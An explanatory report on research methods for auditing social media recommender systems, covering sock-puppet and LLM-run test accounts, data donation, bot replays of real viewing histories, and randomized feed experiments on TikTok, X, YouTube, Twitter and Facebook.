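TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch each video, and attack videos may do well on these hidden measures. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found that toxic and partisan videos consistently drew more engagement in a sample of 51,680 political videos. The *Nature* study calculated that a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as its combined public measure did to explain the gap. The preprint put the figure at 98 times the gap in likes. This is the least convincing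 of the checks because both multiples depend on how small the gap in public engagement was, and nine times a tiny gap may still be small.

Another possible explanation is that Democrats watch more Republican videos than Republicans watch Democratic ones. In a sample of 500 comments, the opposing side wrote 8.5% of the comments on Republican-aligned videos and 12.9% of those on Democratic-aligned ones. This is the opposite of what the explanation would imply, though the difference was not statistically significant.

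The missing transcripts matter if the videos without them had a different political balance. To check, three political science students labelled random samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each party's accounts. Fewer of these videos were political, but the balance between the parties among those that were did not differ significantly from that in the videos with transcripts. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because if 5% of a sample were political, a share near one half of those 100 videos would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study also excluded political videos in Spanish.

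A more serious problem is that the training videos differed in the type of channel as well as the party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while most of the Republican channels belonged to independent creators. The "Democratic" accounts therefore looked like people who follow politicians, and the "Republican" accounts like fans of political commentators. TikTok may group users with similar viewing habits, and fans of commentators may get more partisan feeds whichever party they support. Repeating the study with politicians on both lists, and then with commentators on both, would test this.

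A survey of 1,008 American TikTok users fits the result but adds little evidence for it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report a shift towards their own party's content. But the questions covered March 2024 until the survey, a period that included Donald Trump's election victory, so news about the winner might have produced the same answers.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* says that its findings don't show that TikTok deliberately favoured one side. A deliberate adjustment could produce a partisan gap, but so could a model trained only to hold people's attention, without anyone at TikTok wanting one. The feeds might look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need internal records to tell them apart, such as the ranking settings and the reasons for changing them. The same researchers' 2023 audit of YouTube found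 a left-leaning skew, so their general approach doesn't always find a right-leaning one.

The study best supports the conclusion that new accounts trained in these two ways received unequal feeds, and that public engagement figures don't explain the difference. It can't show what long-standing users saw, or whether the difference changed anyone's vote.

### Accounts run by language models

The TikTok accounts watched every recommended video for ten seconds. Real users react to what they see, and a language model can partly imitate this. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. For each post, the model received the text and a description of the person it was playing, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore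 the post.

There were 14 such descriptions, or personas, each used by 80 accounts. The researchers drew ages, places, education and other details from census data and took political types from a Pew Research Center classification that runs from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left". Each account had eight sessions a day, four on the algorithmic feed and four on the chronological one. The accounts recorded over 200,000 post views in total.

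This design can separate a user's attributes from their behaviour. Suppose 55-year-olds on X see more political posts than 25-year-olds. X might be responding to their age, or older people might like more political posts. In an ordinary comparison both things change at once:

(persona B, displayed age 55) − (persona A, displayed age 25)

The agent study keeps the persona fixed and changes only what X can see:

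(persona A, displayed age 55) − (persona A, displayed age 25)

For each persona, 20 accounts displayed the original details, 20 a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. X received the age as a date of birth, but it could only infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account with a changed birth date still reacted to posts as the original persona would.

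But the accounts didn't all perform the same actions. If X showed the "older" account an angrier post and the model liked the post, X might then show that account more angry posts. The measured effect of age includes these knock-on effects, as it would for a real user.

Before looking at age, gender and location, the researchers compared the two feeds across all the accounts. The last column converts each relative change into percentage points:

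| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification in algorithmic feed | 95% interval | Approximate lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | +1.5 points |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | +4.5 points |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | +3.5 points |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | +5.4 points |
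| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% | +2.2 points |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | −0.4 points |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but political posts had the largest absolute increase. The changes for left-leaning posts and widely followed authors were not statistically significant.

The averages hide large differences between users:

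| Type of post | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| From widely followed authors | −11.0% | +38.4% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

X showed more right-leaning posts to both groups, including the left-leaning personas, so it was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an earlier audit of X during the same election, used 120 sock-puppet accounts and also found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations outside the user's own network.

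The agents' chronological feeds, which served as the baseline, already contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. The agents chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggested accounts, so X's suggestions may have affected both feeds, and comparing the feeds can't measure that shared effect.

Changing the displayed age, gender or location made little difference on average. The researchers ran 18 tests, one for each combination of the three attributes and six types of post. Two had p-values below 0.05. Displaying an older age raised the lift in toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban location lowered the lift in polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

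Averages near zero can hide opposite effects. If changing an account's displayed gender adds three points of political content for one persona and removes three for another, the average effect is zero even though the change affected what X showed to both. When Morosini and colleagues tested each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also found more variation than chance would explain for all six types of post. But each effect was estimated by comparing 20 accounts with 20 others, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory. The results justify a larger test for unequal treatment of particular groups, but they are too weak to identify those groups.

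No one knows how closely GPT-4o's choices match those of the people it imitated. The prompt also encouraged it to act on at least one post in five, much more than most users do. If this bias raises every account's result by the same amount, it cancels out when the researchers compare accounts with the same persona, but not if it changes how X responds to age or gender. It can also affect the amplification figures, because X learns from the model's likes.

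### Adverts shown to minors

Sock-puppet accounts can also test whether a company follows a specific rule. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling, but it counts something as an advert only if someone pays the platform to promote it. A video that a brand pays an influencer to make falls outside that definition unless someone also pays TikTok to promote it.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok using pairs of accounts in Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). After training, each account used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025, watching and liking videos on its topic and skipping the rest. A vision-language model classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos they saw as promotional and sorted these into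 paid TikTok adverts, promotions that the creator had labelled, and unlabelled promotions. Unlabelled promotions made up 55.8% of the promotional videos.

The adult account interested in fitness saw 301 paid TikTok adverts, and the minor account with the same interest saw none. For gaming, the adult saw 208 and the minor saw 7. For beauty, the minor saw more than the adult, 21 compared with 6. The study concludes that TikTok complied with the ban, and the much lower counts for the fitness and gaming minors are consistent with that. But the three minors saw only 28 paid adverts in total, too few to show that TikTok wasn't profiling them, and three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were related to gaming.

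The other promotions closely followed the minors' interests. The table compares each account with the other two minors:

| Minor's interest | Promotions that matched it | Promotions on that topic for the other minors | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | 136 of 148 (91.9%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 86.3 points |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 (88.9%) | 10 of 192 (5.2%) | 83.7 points |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 0 of 193 (0%) | 93.2 points |

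Adult accounts showed the same pattern, with differences of 60 to 87 points. This is probably because the ordinary recommender treats a promotional gaming video like any other gaming video. The audit could have tested this by reporting what share of non-promotional videos matched each account's interest. If that share was also about 90%, TikTok wasn't targeting promotions in particular. Even then, the minor would still be getting personalized marketing, and Solarova and colleagues want to close the gap in the law that allows it.

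The audit has only one account for each combination of age and interest. Its significance tests treat the promotions within an account as independent, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps in these accounts, but six accounts can't show how much the effect varies among teenagers. The researchers also had to judge what counted as an unlabelled promotion from clues such as discount codes, because they couldn't see who had paid whom.

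### How the design changes the result

Some audits of YouTube have found that it steers people towards popular videos, and others that it steers them towards niche and extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues tested whether the audits' methods could explain the disagreement. They trained accounts on 32 videos, either fringe ones such as flat-earth material or popular ones on the same topics. Each account then opened an unrelated starting video, also either fringe or popular, and followed the recommendations from there.

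The starting video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 training videos did, because YouTube gave more weight to recent activity. An auditor who starts from a conspiracy video may therefore mostly learn what YouTube recommends after that video, and could mistake this for how YouTube treats people interested in conspiracies. The study also found that some shortcuts worked, such as using browser cookies instead of logged-in accounts and watching only part of each training video.

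YouTube offered at least 40 recommendations after each video, which makes about ten quadrillion possible ten-step routes, too many for any audit to follow. The researchers followed five routes at a time, with a separate account for each, because watching one video changes what YouTube recommends next.

*Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used a simulation to study how an audit's design affects its findings on Twitter. The researchers trained models to predict likes and retweets, using 16.7 million tweet views that volunteers recorded with a browser add-on. They then built ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 French accounts and varied how the audit measured them. The results depended on both how many accounts a user followed and how many tweets were read per session.

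How much two feeds overlap depends partly on how many tweets are available and how many the auditor reads. If the people an account follows have posted only 40 tweets and the auditor reads up to 50 per session, both feeds show the same 40 tweets in a different order. With 2,000 tweets available, the two feeds might have almost nothing in common. One early Twitter audit read at least 15 tweets per session, using accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, and another read 50 tweets twice a day. Differences in how many tweets were available and read may be enough to make their results differ.

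The simulation's more important result is that ranking favoured whichever political side each user agreed with. The researchers found this when they split users by their politics. Measured across all users, ranking had seemed to amplify the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, as Huszár and colleagues had found on the real Twitter.

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 700 right-leaning users and 300 left-leaning ones. Its chronological feed shows each user 10 posts from their own side and 2 from the other. Its ranked feed shows each user 15 from their own side and 1 from the other.

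| Posts | Views in chronological feed | Views in ranked feed | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning | 7,600 | 10,800 | +42% |
| Left-leaning | 4,400 | 5,200 | +18% |

The ranking rule treats both sides identically, but the right appears to gain more than twice as much because it has more users.

The simulation shows that an apparent bias can arise this way, but not that it did on Twitter. It left out recommendations from accounts the user didn't follow, and its ranking didn't learn from what users did next. The agent study of X did split its accounts by politics, and right-leaning posts still gained in both groups, so a preference for agreeable content can't fully explain that result.

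Even a well-designed audit can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier sock-puppet studies after three years and found significantly different results. A single repeat can't show whether TikTok had changed its algorithm or its users had started posting different videos, so the study recommends running the same audit regularly. This repeat took about nine person-months, and the study suggests automated labelling to reduce the work.

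## Recording what real users see and separating ranking from choice

Test accounts behave the way researchers tell them to, so an auditor who wants to know what long-time users of an app see needs records from those users. The auditor then has to work out how much of each record reflects the system's ranking and how much reflects the person's choices.

### Ways to record a feed

| Method | What the auditor gets | What it misses |
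| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal data export | The platform's own record of a user's activity on every device | Anything the platform leaves out or no longer supplies |
| Browser extension | Every post a web page displays, including those the user ignores | Phone apps |
| Screenshots or screen recordings | What appears on a phone, including inside apps | Anything the user doesn't capture |
| Tracking panel | Web addresses visited and apps opened, often over many months | Most of what happens inside apps, and recommendations the user didn't click |

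EU privacy law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. In data donation, volunteers pass this file on to researchers. The file covers past activity, so the study can't have changed how people behaved. How far back it goes depends on the platform. According to *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, TikTok typically supplies three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days, so a comparison of the two can cover just one week.

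Each entry in TikTok's viewing history contains only a time and a link. The auditor has to look up the video, which may have disappeared, and can't tell from the entry whether the user found it through the feed or a search. Platforms also change their files without warning. Facebook did so during the four-platform study, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of donations. In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) identify 14 problems with these exports and attribute most to platforms not complying with the law.

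Browser extensions give a fuller picture of what users see. The one behind *Auditing the audits* recorded about 150 tweet views for every like or retweet. But the researcher Clément Henin told AlgorithmWatch that only people keen on auditing will install such software.

Exports can also contain private messages from people who never agreed to take part. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, describe tools that filter the file on the volunteer's own device, so researchers receive only what they need. An audit of a feed usually doesn't need the messages, but a study of harassment does, because the length and timing of a message don't show whether it was kind or hostile.

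### Who donates, and how to correct for it

Many people who agree to donate their data never do. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked 913 German Facebook users for two small files. Although 79% agreed, the researchers received usable data from only 38%. Most who explained why they had failed described technical problems. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people to donate TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back.

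Screenshots are not necessarily easier. Keusch and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 76% of participants agreed to upload screenshots of their phone's screen-time page, but only 15% of those who agreed managed to do so. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requesting Facebook and Instagram data for a longer period also reduced participation, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files.

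A low response rate biases the result only if donors see different things from everyone else. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, obtained data from 20% of 345 students and 12% of 2,039 members of an online panel. In both groups, donors were more left-leaning and more confident with technology than the full sample. Donors in the online panel also used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube more often.

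The researchers tried three ways to raise participation and reduce the bias: help from a person, a personal report on the donor's media use, and a video about the research's value to society. None of them did either. Students who had to accept help donated less often than those left to do it alone, perhaps because the appointment took extra effort.

Suppose 20% of a platform's users are heavy users, but they make up half of an audit's 500 donors. Toxic posts are 8% of what heavy users see and 3% of what light users see.

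| | Share of all users | Share of donors | Toxic posts seen | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 20% | 50% | 8% | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 |
| Light users | 80% | 50% | 3% | 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 |

The plain average across donors is 5.5%. Multiplying each donor's result by their weight gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 8% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 3% = 4%, which is the true average across users. The 500 weighted donors give only about as much precision as 368 unweighted ones. The 4% average counts each user equally, however many posts they see. If heavy users see 300 posts a day and light users see 50, toxic posts make up 6% of all views.

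Weighting works here only because the light users who donated see the same things as the light users who didn't. If light users with unpleasant feeds are more willing to donate, and the true figure for all light users is 2%, the right answer is 3.2%, but the weighted estimate is still 4%, and nothing in the donated data would reveal the mistake.

Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often donors and non-donors used Facebook, so auditors can't assume that the two groups always differ in how heavily they use a platform. It is worth asking everyone about their habits before requesting their data, so that auditors can compare donors with non-donors.

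Some samples are too lopsided to correct by weighting. The German newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung collected TikTok histories from 681 people, about 80% of whom voted for the Greens or the Left Party, and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. The sample can still be used to describe what left-wing users watch, but weighting it to match the electorate would make a few right-wing participants represent a very large number of voters.

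Donors may also remove items before they submit a file. In the four-platform study, 13% of first-wave donors did, and they often deleted a large part of a record they edited. They mostly removed searches, comments and lists of accounts. Nobody removed any TikTok viewing history, which is reassuring for audits of feeds, though people with something to hide in their viewing history may not have donated.

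### A viewing history mixes two causes

Even a complete record from a representative sample of users doesn't show what the recommender caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Simply counting clicks would attribute the visit to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity to recommenders, which is probably too high.

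The same problem affects donated social media data. The research organisation NORC analysed such data from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram and found that 10% of users saw about half of the gambling content. The platforms may have singled these users out, or the users may have been keen gamblers who looked for the content. The concentration matters to a regulator worried about addiction in either case, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

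In donated TikTok histories covering the two months before Germany's 2025 federal election, about 5% of the videos were political. Right-wing content was not disproportionately common, and most of the political videos matched the donors' stated preferences. This may be because TikTok learned what people liked, or because people followed and searched for it themselves. These results don't contradict the Republican skew measured with test accounts in the United States, because the country, the election and the method were all different.

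Following people for longer helps less than one might hope. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause. They then compared the YouTube histories from that year of 52 people who had become notably more extreme with those of 286 who had not. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language about grievance.

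Angry videos may have changed these people, or these people may have already been growing angrier and chosen the videos. The first group's exposure to angry language actually fell by about 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, which doesn't look like a steady move toward angrier videos. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the differences because they treated videos watched by the same person as independent. Participants could pause the tracking, and the data don't show when they did.

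### Replaying real histories with bots

Donated data show natural behaviour, but researchers can't control it, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* points out. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, got round this by having bots replay real people's histories. Their method works like this:

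1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched. The researchers used 125 such sequences from a US panel that tracked desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Have four bots, each logged in to an account with a cleared history, watch the first 60 videos. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. Let one bot, the control, continue with the real person's next 60 videos.
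4. Have the other three choose their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
5. Score every video by the political leaning of its channel, and subtract each rule-following bot's average from the control's.

Suppose the real person's last 60 videos average 0.20 on a scale where zero is neutral and higher scores are further right, and the bot that takes the top recommendation averages 0.08. Following YouTube's top recommendations would then have led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices did. If the bot averaged 0.25 instead, that would suggest the recommender was pushing toward videos further right than those the person chose.

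The researchers ran the whole procedure two or three times for most of the sequences. They deliberately included 93 far-right histories, although only about 1% of the histories in their data were far-right.

For people with centrist histories, the four bots ended up watching similarly nonpartisan videos. For people with far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real person had, and the gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. Twenty more far-right videos among the first 60 widened it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation in the partisanship scores. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar recommendations.

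Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more. After such a burst, the gap between what the real person watched and what the recommendation-following bots watched generally grew, so the later viewing seems to reflect the person's changing taste rather than an overreaction by YouTube's recommender.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to a centrist user's. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the centrist user's videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

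The method does not show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. The real person's path already includes videos that YouTube recommended, and years of earlier recommendations may have influenced their taste. The method compares bots that follow recommendations blindly with people who combine recommendations with their own choices. A bot that picks at random from 30 videos will also usually miss the one far-right video among them, while a person looking for it can click on it every time. The average recommendation can therefore be moderate while the system still gives committed users a steady supply of far-right videos.

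The study also had practical limits. The bots replayed viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 on YouTube in early 2023, compressing months of viewing into two or three days. The panel covered only desktop computers, and about 20% of the videos had no partisanship score.

### What happened to the YouTube rabbit hole

Critics had accused YouTube of leading ordinary viewers towards extreme material through successive recommendations, and some early audits gave reason for concern. *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube's recommendations, describes a crawler that started from harmless topics such as martial arts and tiny houses and reached conspiracy videos. Another study in the overview found that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos over time. In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm and said that watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50–70%.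 Nobody can now recreate the older system to test what it did.

A large bot audit from 2023, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found very little escalation. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average video for accounts trained on very right-wing material moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed the recommendations. For very left-wing accounts, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. But these accounts were getting strongly partisan videos from the start. The audit therefore mainly supports the claim that YouTube gives partisans more of what they already watch, and gives little support to the claim that it makes people's viewing more and more extreme.

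*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the audits with the records of real users. In its simulation, blindly following recommendations leads to niche content, including extreme videos. But most simulated users don't want such videos and rarely choose them, so the recommender may learn to show those videos less. A bot that clicks on everything could therefore follow a series of recommendations that hardly any person would. The simulation shows that both sets of findings can be true together, but not that this is the reason on YouTube.

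Studies of real users found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Later experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site found no detectable short-term effect of partisan recommendations on attitudes, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

More recently, Chandio and Nithyanand studied video creators. Channels especially popular with the group that became more extreme used 39.8% more angry language than channels favoured by the other group. Changes in what channels produced tended to come before changes in what people watched, though in the more extreme group, changes in anger also went the other way, from viewing to production. A harmless ranking system wouldn't solve this problem, but the recommender may still be partly responsible, since creators adjust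 their videos to whatever the system rewards.

Overall, the evidence is fairly good that YouTube's desktop recommendations were not a major cause of extreme viewing in the United States in the early 2020s. It is much weaker for phones, other countries, small groups of vulnerable people, and the system YouTube runs today.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Another way to separate ranking from choice is to ask people about the posts. Smitha Milli and her colleagues did this in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed of each of 806 American Twitter users, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order.

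The chronological tweets partly account for choice, because they reflect whom people chose to follow. The ratings add what people think of the tweets themselves, since someone may follow an account for its jokes but dislike its politics.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 standard deviations |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
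| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, overall | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithmic feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithmic feed kept people on the site longer. So for politics at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. But people may misjudge what they want, or give the answer that sounds more respectable.

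The researchers had preregistered the comparison, and using GPT-4's labels for the tweets instead of the readers' own gave similar results. The sample was more Democratic than Twitter users in general and also younger, with 53% under 35 compared with 33% in a national survey. Readers rated the opposing side right after each tweet, so the ratings don't show whether any change in opinion lasted.

The team then built a third feed from the same tweets. Readers had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to seeing more tweets like each one, and the new feed showed the ten they rated highest. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

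However, it did this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. For example, if a Democrat says they don't want to see a polite tweet from a Republican but do want to see a joke mocking Republicans, a feed that follows those answers will drop the polite tweet and keep the joke. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

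A small change in how the researchers broke ties reduced the problem. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the first version ordered them at random. When the researchers instead ranked tied tweets that were less hostile towards the other side higher, this hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. They had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find more civil posts from the other side that people are happy to read.

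### Whether "not interested" works

Platforms rarely survey people about individual posts, but most offer a button for rejecting them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested TikTok's button using cloned accounts. The researchers trained an account on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts by imitating the messages that TikTok's app sends to the company's servers. They could then treat accounts with the same viewing history differently.

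Training had a strong effect. After an account had searched for cooking and watched 25 of the results, 44.5% of its next 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an untrained account. In a first test, the researchers then gave clones of a trained account one of three instructions:

| What the clone did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its next 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
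| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The team then ran 15 larger tests, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of them, and the other five showed no clear difference. Users may have trouble finding the button, though, because it appears only in the "share" menu or after a long press on the video.

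Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. A test counted as a "relapse" if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a clone that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of the 15 tests after skipping and in 5 of the 15 after using the button. Sports betting came back least often.

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, since people who change their minds about cooking would want the feed to adjust. It is more worrying when someone trying to stop gambling watches a few betting videos in a weak moment. A button that permanently blocked the topic would be more useful to that person than one that TikTok treats as another clue about their tastes.

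Many users say that the button does nothing, and the study doesn't refute them. A real person rejects videos less consistently than a bot, and may find even a large reduction inadequate. For example, someone who wanted no videos about dieting might still be dissatisfied if the number fell from 60 a day to 10.

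## Experiments that change people's feeds

Records of real feeds can show that people who see more partisan posts also hold more partisan views, but not whether the posts changed those views. For example, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that among American X users in 2023, those who stayed on the algorithmic feed scored 5.5 points higher on a measure of Republican policy priorities than those who stayed on the chronological one. But the two groups had chosen their feeds before the study began. The chronological users were older, better educated and more interested in news, and they had changed X's default setting. Any of these differences could explain the 5.5-point gap.

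If chance decides who gets which feed, such differences even out, including the ones nobody thought to record. Researchers have arranged this in four main ways:

| Design | What researchers can change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The platform runs the experiment | Anything the company agrees to, on every device and for very large samples | The company helps choose the questions and can alter its system during the study |
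| Participants switch a setting | Only the options the app already offers | Researchers mostly have to trust people to stay on the assigned setting |
| A browser extension reorders posts | Any ranking the researchers can program, without the company's permission | It doesn't reach phone apps |
| Researchers build the feed themselves | Everything about the ranking | The feed only imitates those of the large platforms |

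### When people don't keep to their assigned feed

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcome between the randomly assigned groups, whether or not everyone kept to their assignment. Suppose a chronological feed makes everyone who uses it 2 points warmer towards the opposing party, but 15% of each group use the other group's feed. The chronological group warms by 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points on average and the algorithmic group by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 points, so the intention-to-treat effect is 1.4 points, although the feed's effect on its users is 2.

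Dropping the people who disobeyed would be a mistake. Those who abandon a chronological feed may be the ones who most enjoy political fights, and without them the two groups would no longer be alike. Researchers can instead divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in actual use:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the feed in one group − share using it in the other) = 1.4 ÷ (0.85 − 0.15) = 2

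Compliers are people who would use whichever feed they were given. The formula assumes that the assignment affects people only through the feed they use. The figure before division may be more useful to a regulator, because some people would also switch back if a law changed the default.

### The 2020 Meta experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known of them. The researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left others with the usual ranked one. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

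According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), putting Facebook feeds in chronological order raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, but posts from the other side fell too, from 20.7% to 18.7%. People spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. The researchers detected no change in affective polarization, views on issues, knowledge of the news, or whether people said they had voted.

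Other experiments in the project changed the feed in more targeted ways:

- Removing all reshared posts reduced the amount of political news people saw. It had no detectable effect on polarization, though people knew slightly less about the news.
- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes how researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users. None of eight measures of attitudes moved, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.
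- Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70%. They found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of this material.
- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, removed political adverts, again without a detectable effect on political attitudes.

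"No detectable effect" here means a small effect or none. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that in the three 2023 experiments, the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If party ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6 points.

The treatments were also smaller than they sound. Untrustworthy sources supplied only about 3% of what ordinary Facebook participants saw in the chronological-feed study, so removing 70% of that content would replace about two posts in every hundred. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher worries that platforms will use the newest result to exonerate themselves. That result is good evidence that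 removing those posts would not change most users' beliefs, but much weaker evidence about feeds in which such posts are common.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

Facebook's ranked feed changed during the chronological-feed experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

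The fall matters because the ranked feed was the basis for comparison. Guess and colleagues had reported that its share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's, which readers could take as a description of Facebook's normal ranking. They did acknowledge that the results might have differed under another ranking system. That caveat answers the criticism in general terms, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the ranked feed changed halfway through.

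If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been roughly 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% lower instead of 41%. The drop overlapped with only about 50 of the experiment's 91 days, which makes the correction smaller. On the other hand, a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect, and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. On these figures, the emergency changes made the ranked feed look better than usual, but its share of untrustworthy content would still have been lower than the chronological feed's without them.

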